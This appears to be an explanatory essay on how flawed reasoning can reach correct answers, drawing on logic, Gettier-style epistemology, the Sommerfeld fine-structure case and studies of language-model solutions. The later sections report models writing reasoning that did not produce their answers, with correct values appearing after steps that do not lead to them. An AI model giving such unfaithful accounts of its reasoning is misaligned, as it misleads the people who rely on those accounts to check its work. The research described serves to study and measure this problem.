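# Right Answers from Wrong Reasoning, and How the Quality of Explanations Is Studied

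## Judging an answer and judging the reasoning behind it

An explanation gives reasons for an answer. A reader can judge whether the answer is correct and, separately, whether the reasons support it. The two judgments usually agree. Philosophers, psychologists, education researchers and, more recently, AI researchers study the cases where they don't, because bad reasoning can lead to a correct answer and a persuasive explanation can lead people to accept a wrong one.

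Someone simplifying 16/64 might strike out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom and write 1/4. The answer is correct, since 16 goes into 64 exactly four times, but the method is invalid. Cancelling works when the top and bottom share a factor, and 6 divides neither 16 nor 64. The 6 in 16 stands for six units, while the 6 in 64 stands for six tens. Striking out the 3s in 13/32 by the same method gives 1/2, although 13/32 is about 0.41.

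Algebra shows when striking out a shared digit, as in 16/64, gives the right answer. If the numerator has the digits a and b, and the denominator has the digits b and c, the fraction is (10a + b)/(10b + c), and striking out b leaves a/c. Cross-multiplying shows that the two are equal only when c(9a + b) = 10ab. For 16/64 both sides are 60, but for 13/32 they are 24 and 30. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists the only four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which the trick works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. There are 360 proper fractions of this form with no zeros, so the rule fails on 356 of them, but someone who had seen only the other four would always have gotten the right answer with it.

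### Premises, steps and soundness

In logic, an argument draws a conclusion from statements called premises. A step in the argument is valid if its result must be true whenever the statements it rests on are true. Reasoning is sound if every premise is true and every step is valid.

The two requirements are independent, as examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* show. In one, every toaster is a gold object and every gold object is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. The reasoning is valid, but the premises are false. In another, from the lifetime of Pope John Paul II, all popes live at the Vatican and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so he is a pope. Each statement was true, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises. If it did, the same pattern would prove that the Earth is a basketball, because all basketballs are round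 and the Earth is round.

Digit-striking fits either description. A pupil who only strikes out the 6s has taken an invalid step. If the pupil also states the rule that removing a shared digit leaves a fraction's value unchanged, then 1/4 does follow, but from a false premise. The reasoning is unsound either way, but whether the flaw is a step or a premise can depend on how much of the reasoning the writer puts on paper.

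A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but an unsound argument can have one too, as in the pope example. It is therefore a mistake to infer that an argument is sound because its conclusion is true, or to reject a conclusion because one argument for it has failed.

Much everyday reasoning is looser than this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* gives the example that most Greeks eat olives and Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates eats olives. This argument is inductive, meaning its premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. Logicians call an inductive argument cogent if its premises are true and strongly support the conclusion, but that conclusion can still be false. Logic slides from Texas A&M University describe a car park where vandals damaged 90 percent of the cars overnight. Since Michael's car was there, it is reasonable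 to infer that vandals damaged it, but the same inference would be wrong for one in ten of the cars.

### The four combinations

An answer is correct or incorrect, and the reasoning behind it is sound or flawed, which makes four combinations.

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | A shopper reads three prices, £4, £7 and £9, adds them properly and expects to pay £20. | A shopper expects the bakery to be open at nine, because it has opened by then every weekday for years. Today the baker is ill. |
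| **Flawed reasoning** | The shopper misreads the £7 as £8 and the £9 as £8, and still expects to pay £20. | The shopper misreads the £7 as £1 and expects to pay £14. |

The reasoning in the bakery case is sound only in the looser, inductive sense. Under the strict definition, sound reasoning cannot lead to a wrong answer. The shopper who misread two prices reached the right total by luck, and philosophers dispute whether such a person knows the total.

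Some recent evidence on how often each combination occurs comes from language models, AI systems that learn to predict text and can answer questions and write explanations. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, sorted physics solutions into the four boxes. They had three leading models each answer 79 very hard questions in numbered steps. Each of the 237 solutions received one label for whether the final answer was correct and another for the first step, if any, that contained a false claim. In 130 solutions, the answer was correct and no step was false. In 83, the answer was wrong, and all of these contained a false step because a wrong answer is itself a false claim. The remaining 24 reached the correct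 answer despite a false step.

The figure of 24 is less certain than the others. It leaves out solutions whose only fault was a missing justification, because the team did not count plausible but unproved claims as errors. The reasoning was also harder to judge than the answer. Physicists and a separate review by two language models agreed about the final answer on 95.6% of the solutions they both covered, but agreed about whether there was an error on only 79.3%. The lead author personally decided the label for 16 of the 24.

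Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can look orderly. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of language models on medical questions, compares a smaller and a larger model on one exam question. Both wrote fluent, confident explanations of the same length and form, but they differed on a single anatomical fact, which decided the answer. According to the study, the models it tested typically reached wrong answers this way, by reasoning coherently from one false premise.

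### Arguing that, explaining why, reporting how

The word "explanation" has several meanings. A person asked "why?" may argue that something is true, take its truth for granted and say why it is so, or report how they came to believe it. "Because" can introduce all three. Govier (2018), in *Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different*, considers someone who believes in God because they learned religion at their mother's knee. This is quite plausible as a report of where the belief came from, since people tend to keep the beliefs they grew up with. But as an argument that God exists, it needs the further premise that most of what people learn that way is true, which Govier thinks is almost certainly false.

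Showing that something is true also differs from explaining why it is true. In a case that Govier takes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, doctors are almost always right when they predict that a child will catch measles, and Doctor Smith has predicted that Susan will. This is a good reason to expect Susan to catch measles, but it does not explain why she will, because the prediction does not cause the illness, as contact with an infected child or a missed vaccination might. A fact can also explain an outcome without being a good reason to expect it. Suppose fewer than 5% of people who receive a certain dose of radiation develop leukaemia. The dose is then a poor basis for predicting that a particular patient will develop it, but if the patient does, the dose explains why.

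The logic textbook author S.N. Thomas wanted to drop the distinction between argument and explanation, saying that many passages do both jobs at once. Govier agrees that some do. One, from a 1971 report on cable television, describes the industry as new and still without massive vested interests. Those facts are evidence that the public can still shape the industry, and they are also why it can. But Govier replies that the standards differ even where the words are the same, which seems right. The measles argument does well as an argument and very badly as an account of the illness, so if we used a single standard for both, we would get one of those verdicts wrong.

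### Three faults

The explanation for a correct answer can be defective in different ways. Its argument may be unsound. It may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not state the reasons or causes that actually produced the answer. Or its argument may be sound but not explain why the answer is true.

Each fault can occur without the others. Suppose a teacher asks whether 371 + 249 is even or odd, and a pupil correctly says it is even.

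The pupil may say that the sum is even because both numbers have three digits, and may really have used that rule. The argument is unsound, since 371 + 248 is 619, which is odd, but the pupil has reported it honestly.

The pupil might instead have copied "even" from a neighbour. When the teacher asks for a reason, the pupil says that two odd numbers always add up to an even one, because each consists of pairs with one left over, and the two left over make another pair. This argument is sound and shows why the sum has to be even, but the pupil didn't use it to get the answer.

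The pupil could also add the two odd numbers, get 620, and explain that the sum is even because it ends in 0. This explanation is sound and faithful to the pupil's reasoning, and it proves that the sum is even, but it doesn't show why two odd numbers must have an even sum.

A teacher would respond differently to each case, and might correct the rule, set another sum with the neighbour out of sight, or ask whether the result holds for every pair of odd numbers. Even a careful reading of the pupil's argument won't reveal that the answer was copied, because the fault lies in how the argument relates to the way the pupil got the answer.

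Practical labelling schemes can miss reasoning that was made up after the answer but still supports it. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a study of reasoning models, sensibly uses separate fields for logical failure, for reasoning made up after the answer, and for a lucky guess, meaning a correct answer with an invalid or irrelevant path to it. But the second label applies only if the reasoning "seems reverse-engineered and does not support the conclusion", so it would not cover a pupil who copies an answer and then writes a good argument for it.

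The faults can also occur together. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted a language model's correct but unsound solutions to mathematics problems into types. One type is numerical coincidence, which they illustrate with 16/64. In another, the correct value appears after several confused lines that lead nowhere. Such an argument is plainly unsound, and it is also hard to believe that the written steps produced the answer, which the model may have remembered.

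### The next case

Flawed reasoning that worked once is a practical problem because people and models use it again. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) describes a pupil who works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 to get 3 and then, "since there are negatives", writing −3, which is correct. The same method gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. A tutor who marks only answers will mark the first one correct and leave the faulty rule uncorrected. Expert raters had labelled the 20,964 real pupil responses in the study's data for both reasoning and answer. About 60% were correct with sound reasoning, 38% were incorrect and showed a misconception, and 2% were correct with flawed reasoning. That last group is small, but marking only the answers would not identify any of those pupils as needing help.

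The same thing can happen when a solver infers a rule from examples. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. They judged the finished grid and the stated rule separately, for people and for three reasoning models. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle. The model Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as numbers, instead gave the rule of finding the numbers that occur least often, sorting them, and taking the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and produced the correct output, but the numbers are arbitrary codes for colours, so recolouring the grid can break it.

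Beger and colleagues call such a rule unintended rather than incorrect. About 27% of the correct grids from OpenAI's o3 were based on unintended or incorrect rules, compared with about 7% for people. But the people worked from pictures, which may have steered them away from numerical shortcuts, and the team could not classify about 19% of the people's rules.

Judging only the answers can also underrate a solver. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. So in at least some of its failures, it found the intended rule but applied it incorrectly. That reasoning was still unsound, because the last step went wrong, but a teacher would mark it differently from reasoning based on the wrong rule.

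The reasoning behind an answer matters less when someone can check the answer by other means. In Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers behind the grid puzzles, gives the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures. Nobody knows what statistical associations it relies on, but they seem to work. If a laboratory can measure the protein, bad reasoning behind a good prediction does little harm. Mitchell still wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust these systems even in fields where they can't verify the results. In those fields, readers may have to judge an answer mostly by its reasoning.

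## Whether a correct belief held for bad reasons is knowledge

Whether the shopper who misread two prices knows the total depends on what knowledge requires besides a true belief. On the traditional account, it requires justification, meaning good enough reasons for the belief. This rules out lucky guesses, but it counts some people as knowing a truth that they reached by reasoning carefully from a false premise.

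### Ten coins in the wrong pocket

*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gives two counterexamples to the traditional account. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. From this strong evidence, Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

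The step is valid, but the premise is false, because Smith himself will get the job. Smith also happens to have ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. So the conclusion is true, Smith believes it, and he has good evidence for it. Yet Gettier writes that Smith clearly does not know it, because the belief is true on account of the coins in Smith's own pocket and his reasons for it concern the coins in Jones's pocket.

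The puzzle is much older than Gettier's paper. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described meat roasting over a fire that has not begun to smoke. The meat attracts a swarm of insects. Someone far away sees the dark swarm, mistakes it for smoke, and correctly says that there is a fire.

An early repair added the condition that knowledge may not rest on a false premise. This is too strict. Bernecker (2022), in *Knowledge from Falsehood and Truth-Closeness*, imagines someone with twelve good reasons for a belief, eleven of which are true. If the eleven are strong enough by themselves, the person has knowledge despite the false one. Defenders of the condition therefore say that knowledge may not rest *essentially* on a false premise.

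Requiring that a belief not rest on a false premise also fails to rule out some cases. In a well-known example, Henry drives through an area full of fake barns, which are painted fronts, and happens to look at the only real one. He correctly believes that it is a barn, but most philosophers who discuss the case say he doesn't know this, because he would have believed the same of any of the fakes. Henry doesn't seem to have used a false premise, since he just looked. So avoiding false premises isn't enough to make a justified true belief knowledge, though it might still be necessary.

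### The miscounted audience

Ted Warfield argued in 2005 that a person can gain knowledge by reasoning from a false premise. In one of his cases, a speaker counts 53 people at his talk, with some care, and concludes that his 100 handouts are enough. There are only 52 people, because he counted one person again after they changed seats. In the other case, he has a meeting at 7pm and complete confidence in his watch. He concludes that he isn't late because it is exactly 2:58pm, when it is actually 2:56pm. Both premises are false, but he still seems to know that he has enough handouts and that he isn't late. People rely on rough counts and inexact clocks all the time, and if they couldn't learn anything that way, they would know much less than we suppose.

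*Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood* (Ball and Blome-Tillmann, 2014) defends the principle that Warfield's cases threaten. Under this principle, anyone who knows a conclusion, and believes it solely because of a competent deduction from certain premises, also knows those premises. Nobody can know that there are 53 people in a room of 52. So if the speaker knows that he has enough handouts, his belief must rest on something else.

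Ball and Blome-Tillmann argue that the speaker's knowledge that he has enough handouts rests on a true belief close to the false one. The speaker knows that his count came to 53. From this he forms an explicit belief that there are exactly 53 people and a tacit belief that there are about 53. The tacit belief is true, and it is enough to support his conclusion, because about 53 is far fewer than 100. To show that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, they suppose that someone who has counted the room fifteen times tells the speaker that there are certainly not 53 people in it, and they point out that he would not start to worry about his handouts.

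They contrast this with a case in which the false step does matter. Bill, who lives in Pittsburgh, wonders whether to take his winter coat to Toronto in March. He finds that the average low there is −5°C and tries to convert it to Fahrenheit. He misremembers the formula, and he also mistypes the numbers, entering 5 for −5 and adding 3 and 2 where he meant to add 32. He then divides by 5, multiplies by 9, and gets 18°F. He concludes that he needs the coat, which is correct. But with the same wrong formula and no typing errors he would have got about 49°F and left it at home, so he doesn't know that he needs it. (The paper's own conversion is wrong as well. It gives 15°F, when −5°C is 23°F, but the example works anyway.)

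Warfield anticipated the appeal to a nearby truth and objected that it would make Gettier cases count as knowledge. Suppose someone mistakes a toy in the yard for a dog and infers that there is an animal in the yard. There is one, a squirrel hidden behind the brush. The nearby truth is "There is a dog or a squirrel in the yard", which the person's evidence supports. Ball and Blome-Tillmann reply that the person must also know the nearby truth, and in this example the person doesn't.

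Montminy (2014), in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, makes the same reply and then considers what else the owner of the watch has reason to believe. Suppose a radio signal keeps the watch in step with an atomic clock, and the owner knows that any error would be slight. If he learned that it was not exactly 2:58, he would still have good reason to think that it was about 3pm, so he knows that he isn't late. Now suppose he has no idea what the watch does when the signal fails. If he learned that it was not exactly 2:58, the watch could be hours off for all he could tell. Montminy concludes that in this case he never knew that he was on time. Inferring "about 3pm" directly from the watch, without first inferring the exact time, would not help, because he would still be relying on the watch being exactly right.

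Federico Luzzi, who coined the name "counter-closure" for the principle that Ball and Blome-Tillmann defend, sides with Warfield. Montminy reports Luzzi's objection that the speaker did reason from the false premise, even though he could have reasoned from a true one. Montminy answers that how a belief arose and what makes it knowledge are separate matters. For example, long odds may lead someone to believe that their lottery ticket lost, but they come to know it only when they hear the result. Similarly, the speaker may have formed his belief from the exact figure, while the rough figure now sustains it.

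That is a fair distinction, but the recount doesn't quite prove it applies to the speaker. It shows which reason he would fall back on, and people can fall back on reasons they weren't using before.

Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, doubt that people always have tacit beliefs such as "about 53", or that they rely on them. In their view, the speaker knows that his count came to 53 and that a count like this one is accurate to within about five people, and he infers from this that there are fewer than 100 people in the room. Hofmann and Kohl call this reflective knowledge, because it concerns how the speaker forms his belief. If he also believes that there are exactly 53 people, that belief is false but does no harm. If he has no idea how accurate his counting is, he does not know that he has enough handouts.

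This account suits counts, clocks and other measurements, which Hofmann and Kohl regard as the standard cases. It doesn't cover Peter Klein's example of a girl whose parents tell her that Santa will put presents under the tree, and who infers that there will be presents. Hofmann and Kohl say that she also knows there were presents in earlier years, which is a good reason to expect more. A child too young to remember an earlier Christmas would not have that reason. A new form of Luzzi's objection also applies even to the speaker. Most people would agree, if asked, that their counts can be off by a few, but that doesn't show they relied on this when they drew the conclusion.

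### Having a reason and believing for it

Much of the dispute about the handouts therefore depends on which of several available reasons is the basis for the speaker's belief. The same question also arises when nobody has used a false premise about the subject. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, describes two jurors who hear the same substantial evidence that a defendant is innocent. One believes it because of the evidence. The other remains undecided until he reads in his horoscope that he should see the best in people today, and then he believes it too. Both jurors are right and have good reasons for their belief, but only the first believes it for those reasons.

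Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. They say both jurors have *propositional* justification, because their evidence supports the belief. Only the juror who relied on the evidence has *doxastic* justification, which means her belief itself is justified. Like the pupil who copied "even" from a neighbour, the superstitious juror could give a sound argument if asked, but that argument would not be the reason he believed.

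The basing relation is hard to define. On the causal account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason produces or sustains it. This gives the right result for the jurors, since the trial evidence neither produced nor sustained the superstitious juror's belief. But a belief can cause another without being a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example from Alvin Plantinga in which someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea and scalds their leg. Their belief that they see Sylvia helps to cause their belief that their leg hurts, but it is not their reason for believing it.

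Neta (2015), in *Basing is Conjuring*, describes a subtler case. So-Hyun notices a dog only because her friend Adede points at it and calls it a Chinese Crested. The remark reminds So-Hyun what the breed looks like, and she concludes that the dog is one. The remark is part of why she believes this, but since she doesn't trust Adede about dogs, it is not a reason for which she believes it.

John Turri tried to repair the causal account by requiring the reason to cause the belief through one of the person's settled habits of thought. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of work on basing, questions whether this is enough, using the example of a pessimist who thinks "yet so much food is bad" whenever he thinks "some food is good". The habit is a settled part of his character, but the goodness of some food is not his reason for believing that so much of it is bad.

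Others hold a belief-based account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person believes that it is a good reason for that belief. Keith Lehrer's story of a superstitious lawyer made this account attractive. The lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because the cards say so. He then finds a complicated but decisive proof of this and sees that it works, but feelings about the case run so high that he could not accept the conclusion without his faith in the cards. Lehrer thought that the proof gave the lawyer knowledge even though it did not cause his belief. Alvin Goldman disagreed, and the lawyer does closely resemble the juror with the horoscope.

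The belief-based account also gives strange results in other cases. Ezekiel believes whatever his cult leader tells him. One day the leader says that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. On the belief-based account, his belief about what he had for breakfast would now rest on his belief in God, which would be odd.

On the dispositional account, in the version Bondy (2017) describes in *Epistemic basing relation*, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. Joseph Tolliver's pendulum example, which he devised against a related theory, is a problem for this account too. A student measures the length of a pendulum and uses it to calculate how long each swing takes. Her belief about the swing rests on her belief about the length, not the other way round. But if she discovered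 she was wrong about the swing, she would also doubt her measurement of the length, so the account implies that each belief rests on the other. A defender could reply that losing a reason means forgetting it, not finding out that it is false, but people often forget where they learned something and go on believing it.

Bondy mentions another approach, which looks at the reasons people would give if asked, but people are sometimes mistaken about their own reasons. Bondy and Carter say that philosophers have not agreed on any account of basing that escapes counterexamples. The disagreement matters most in cases like the lawyer's, and less in the case of the two jurors, where it is clear who relied on the evidence.

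Nearly all philosophers who write about basing say that a belief is justified only if it rests on a good reason. *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* (Silva, 2015) challenges this with a comparison from ethics. If Jack feeds starving children only so that he can extract mildly exploitative favours from them later, he deserves criticism, but feeding them is still permissible. Silva suggests that we can treat beliefs the same way. Miss Not has heard good evidence that a defendant is guilty, but she believes he is guilty because he looks suspicious. Her belief may be justified even though she deserves no credit for it.

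Silva claims only that this is a reasonable reading, and he makes an exception for knowledge. Miss Not does not know that the defendant is guilty, because judging people by their looks could easily have led her to a false belief. So even if Silva's challenge succeeds, it would not show that a correct belief held for bad reasons is knowledge.

### The road to Larissa

Miss Not will cast the same vote as a juror who followed the evidence, so it may not be obvious what she lacks. Plato raised this problem in his dialogue *Meno*. Socrates observes that a guide with a correct opinion about the road to the city of Larissa will get travellers there just as well as a guide who knows the way. Meno wonders why people then value knowledge more than correct opinion. Socrates answers that correct opinions don't stay in the mind for long. He compares them to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran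 away unless someone tied them down, and says that working out why an opinion is true ties it down in the same way.

People often hold on to what they know, but holding on to a belief isn't the same as knowing it. A guide who only guessed the way may turn back when the road seems to bend in the wrong direction. A stubborn guide, though, could hold on to a lucky guess for life, and a guide who knows the way could be talked out of it.

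Reliabilists instead hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as good eyesight. On this view, knowledge is better than a lucky guess because it has a better source. Linda Zagzebski objects that a good cup of espresso tastes no better for having come from a machine that usually makes good espresso. Similarly, if we value reliable processes only because they lead to true beliefs, a belief that is already true seems to gain nothing from having come from one.

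Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson reply that knowledge makes further true beliefs more likely. Someone with a reliable coffee machine can expect another good cup tomorrow, and someone who found the road by a reliable method will probably find the next road too. This explains why the pupil with a faulty rule needs help even after a correct answer. However, it places the extra value of knowledge in later beliefs, so it gives no reason to prefer the guide who knows on a journey that nobody will repeat.

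The comparison also assumes that both guides are right. A traveller choosing between them usually can't tell whether either one is, so how each guide reached their opinion matters a great deal. This doesn't solve Plato's problem, because it doesn't show that good reasons make a true belief any better in itself. But it explains much of our interest in other people's reasons.

### Which false steps do harm

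Nobody in the handout debate thinks every false step destroys knowledge. Those who say the speaker knows despite the false premise still have to explain why Smith, with his ten coins, does not know.

A false premise can be as close to the truth as 53 is to 52 and still prevent knowledge. Bernecker shows this by changing Gettier's case. Smith again counts ten coins in Jones's pocket, but this time he cautiously concludes that the man who will get the job has nine, ten or eleven. Smith gets the job and has nine. The two pockets differ by only one coin, but his conclusion still isn't knowledge. Bill's 18°F was only five degrees from the right figure, and he didn't have knowledge either.

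Two other tests do better. The first is whether the conclusion would lose its support if the person learned that the premise was false. The speaker can learn that there are not 53 people and still have good reason to think he has enough handouts. If Smith learned that Jones would not get the job, he would have no reason to believe anything about the winner's pocket. The second test, called safety, is whether the same reasoning could easily have led to a false conclusion. Bernecker attributes it to Warfield and Luzzi, among others. To run short of handouts, the speaker would have had to miss at least 48 people, whereas Smith could easily have had nine coins in his pocket, or none. Safety also explains why Henry lacks knowledge among the fake barns, where there was no false premise to correct.

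The shopper who misread two prices fails both tests. The shopper does not know that the total is £20, because the answer is right only because the two mistakes happened to cancel. But if the shopper had only wanted to know whether a £50 note would be enough, the same misreadings would have been harmless. A false step seems to be harmless when the conclusion leaves plenty of room for the error and the person has good reason to think that the error is not large. It prevents knowledge when the conclusion is true by coincidence, for example because of a second mistake, or because someone else happened to have the right number of coins in their pocket.

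Safety is harder to apply in mathematics. The fraction 16/64 necessarily equals 1/4, so a pupil's belief that it does could not have been false, however the pupil arrived at it. Philosophers therefore often ask whether the pupil's method would give correct answers to similar questions. Striking out a shared digit almost never does, so a pupil who uses that rule does not know that 16/64 is 1/4.

But, as Bernecker notes, any piece of reasoning belongs to many types of method, some more reliable than others. Another pupil might strike out digits only in the four fractions for which a teacher has confirmed the result, a method that never fails. Both pupils would write the same thing, so we would have to find out why each struck out the 6s to tell which of them knows the answer.

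## How flawed reasoning arrives at correct answers

Striking out the 6s in 16/64 works because of a coincidence in those digits. The shopper who misread two prices got the right total because the two mistakes cancelled out. Bad reasoning can reach a correct answer in several other ways, some much more likely than others to work again.

### Errors that cancel

When two errors cancel, correcting only one of them makes the answer wrong. The shopper's prices were £4, £7 and £9, and the shopper read both the £7 and the £9 as £8, which still gave the correct total of £20. If the shopper then corrects only the £7, the total falls to £19, even though the reasoning has improved.

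The form of a question can also hide errors. Mang and colleagues, who sorted a language model's correct but unsound solutions into types, describe a problem in which the solver must find a probability, write it as a fraction m/n, and give only the sum m + n. The correct probability is 7/22, but a solver who gets 9/20 by a wrong method will also answer 29.

Errors have cancelled in physics too. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, because its electron can have only certain energies. In 1887 Albert Michelson found that one of hydrogen's spectral lines was a close pair. Physicists call this splitting fine structure, and in 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld derived a formula that predicted it accurately. He assumed that the electron moves around the nucleus in an ellipse, that only certain ellipses are possible, and that the electron's mass grows with its speed, as relativity requires.

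Pizzochero (2025) explains in *Two Wrongs Make One Right* that, in modern physics, electrons don't travel along ellipses, and the splitting comes from the electron's spin, a built-in angular momentum that nobody knew about in 1916. Yet when C.G. Darwin and Walter Gordon solved Paul Dirac's new equation, which includes spin, for hydrogen in 1928, they got exactly Sommerfeld's formula.

Keppeler, in *Torus quantization for spinning particles*, shows where the errors offset one another. Sommerfeld described the electron's motion with two whole numbers, one for its movement towards and away from the nucleus and one for its movement around it. He left out two corrections. Because the electron behaves as a wave, each number should be larger by 1/2. Spin then adds or subtracts another 1/2, depending on its direction. If Sommerfeld's number is N, the corrected number is one of these:

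N + 1/2 + 1/2 = N + 1

N + 1/2 − 1/2 = N

Both are whole numbers, so the possible energies are the same as Sommerfeld's. Spin contributes exactly 1/2 for the movement around the nucleus whenever the forces are the same in every direction. In this problem, it also happens to contribute exactly 1/2 for the movement towards and away from the nucleus, and Keppeler calls the result a "freak of nature".

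Making only one of the corrections makes the prediction wrong. *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions* (Suslov, 2024) compares the formulas. In Sommerfeld's, the fine-structure correction is proportional to n/k − 3/4, where n is the number of the energy level and k is a whole number from 1 to n. At the second level, k is 1 or 2, so n/k is 2 or 1, a difference of 1. An equation that treats the electron as a wave but leaves out spin has 1/2 and 3/2 in place of 1 and 2, so n/k is 4 or 4/3, a difference of 8/3. The predicted splitting is therefore too large by a factor of 8/3, a figure that *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) also gives. Erwin Schrödinger worked out this version and withdrew his paper on it.

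Philosophers care about this case because a well-known argument for believing successful theories is that their success would otherwise be a coincidence. Vickers (2020), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, doubts that two errors simply cancelled. He points out that the errors are not independent, since spin is built into Dirac's theory and nobody can remove it to see what difference it makes. Pizzochero reports that Vickers concludes Sommerfeld's theory shared enough mathematical structure with Dirac's to yield the right formula.

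That may well explain why the two formulas have the same form. But Schrödinger's withdrawn version shows that wave mechanics without spin gives the wrong splitting, so Sommerfeld would have lost his correct result if he had added wave mechanics alone. His theory also failed to give the number of states at each energy, so testing it on that number would have exposed the flaw.

Pizzochero adds a simpler case. In 1900 Paul Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of ordinary particles, and predicted how well a metal conducts heat compared with electricity. The prediction depends on the square of the electrons' speed multiplied by their heat capacity. At room temperature, Drude's squared speed was about 100 times too small and his heat capacity about 100 times too large. The result was within a factor of about two of the measured value, but correcting either error alone would have put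 it out by a factor of roughly 100. (Drude also made a slip that doubled his result, which brought it even closer.)

### Errors and assumptions that happen to do no harm

A single error can leave the final answer correct if it affects only something the answer doesn't depend on. In one of Mang and colleagues' examples, a solver gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x, which is 5 either way.

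A faulty method can also give the right answer to one problem and fail on others. In another of their problems, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the solver has to find where it started. Going back six rounds takes 18 moves, but a model counted each move as a round and went back only six moves, or two rounds. It still got the correct answer, (−7, −1), because two rounds of this process return any point to its starting position. The model's solution did not mention this. If each round had consisted of three upward shifts, the same mistake would have given a wrong answer.

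An unproved assumption can also turn out to be true. Asked for the largest possible area of a triangle with a perimeter of 12, a solver might assume that all the sides are equal and get about 6.9. The equilateral triangle does have the largest area, but the solver has not ruled out other shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 did something similar when Mang and colleagues asked how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The model found one pair by trial, reported that some other attempts had failed, and claimed that this pair was the only one. The answer was correct, since the equation holds only for a = 1/2 and b = 1, but the model had not shown that the left side is larger than the right for every other pair.

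Checking a few cases and assuming that the rest are the same is also risky. A solver who finds that n² + n is even for 1, 2 and 3 may conclude that it is always even. That conclusion is correct, because n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive whole numbers must be even. But the same reasoning would suggest that n² + n + 41 is always prime, when it is prime for every n from 1 to 39 but equals 41 × 41 when n is 40.

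A solver can also guess. Random guessing on a question with four options gives the right answer a quarter of the time, and the solver can then write a justification for whichever option they picked.

The solver may also know the answer in advance. Mang and colleagues describe a solution in which a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then writes the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line.

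The written solution doesn't always show which of these happened. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and writes that this equals 12. The answer is correct, and Advani says the flaw is the 0.2, which should be 0.15. But 80 × 0.2 is 16, so there is a second mistake. It may have cancelled the first by chance, or the model may already have had the answer 12 and written a calculation to fit it.

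### Six types of flawed solution

Mang and colleagues counted how often a small language model made each type of error. The model has four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the team had trained it with rewards for correct final answers. It answered 170 mathematics questions, most of them from competitions, four times each. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted a list of error types. Four doctoral students then checked the solutions and revised the list.

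| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0, when in fact it is 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Striking out the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Checking that n² + n is even for 1, 2 and 3, and concluding that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct value after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
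| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Errors that cancel each other out are classified under outcome irrelevance. The classification has no separate type for guessing from a few options because most of the questions were open-ended.

The faults vary a lot in seriousness. Of the 131 in the table, 73 are neglected preconditions, overgeneralizations or unverified assumptions. In these, the model mostly failed to check or prove something that was true, and an extra line or two might repair some of the solutions. Repairing a numerical coincidence or a miracle step requires a different argument.

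A single solution can also contain several faults. In one case, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two failed guesses, it suddenly produced the correct pair, tested it only for n = 1, and claimed that it always worked. It then made a calculation error while arguing that there were no other solutions.

### Did the model already have the answer?

Mang and colleagues suspected from the miracle steps that the model could get some answers without its written reasoning. To test this, they made it answer without any working and used a search to collect its top 64 candidates. The correct answer was among the 64 for between 33% and 73% of the problems, depending on the question set. It was among them for 83% of the problems that the model had solved with a miracle step, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed solution.

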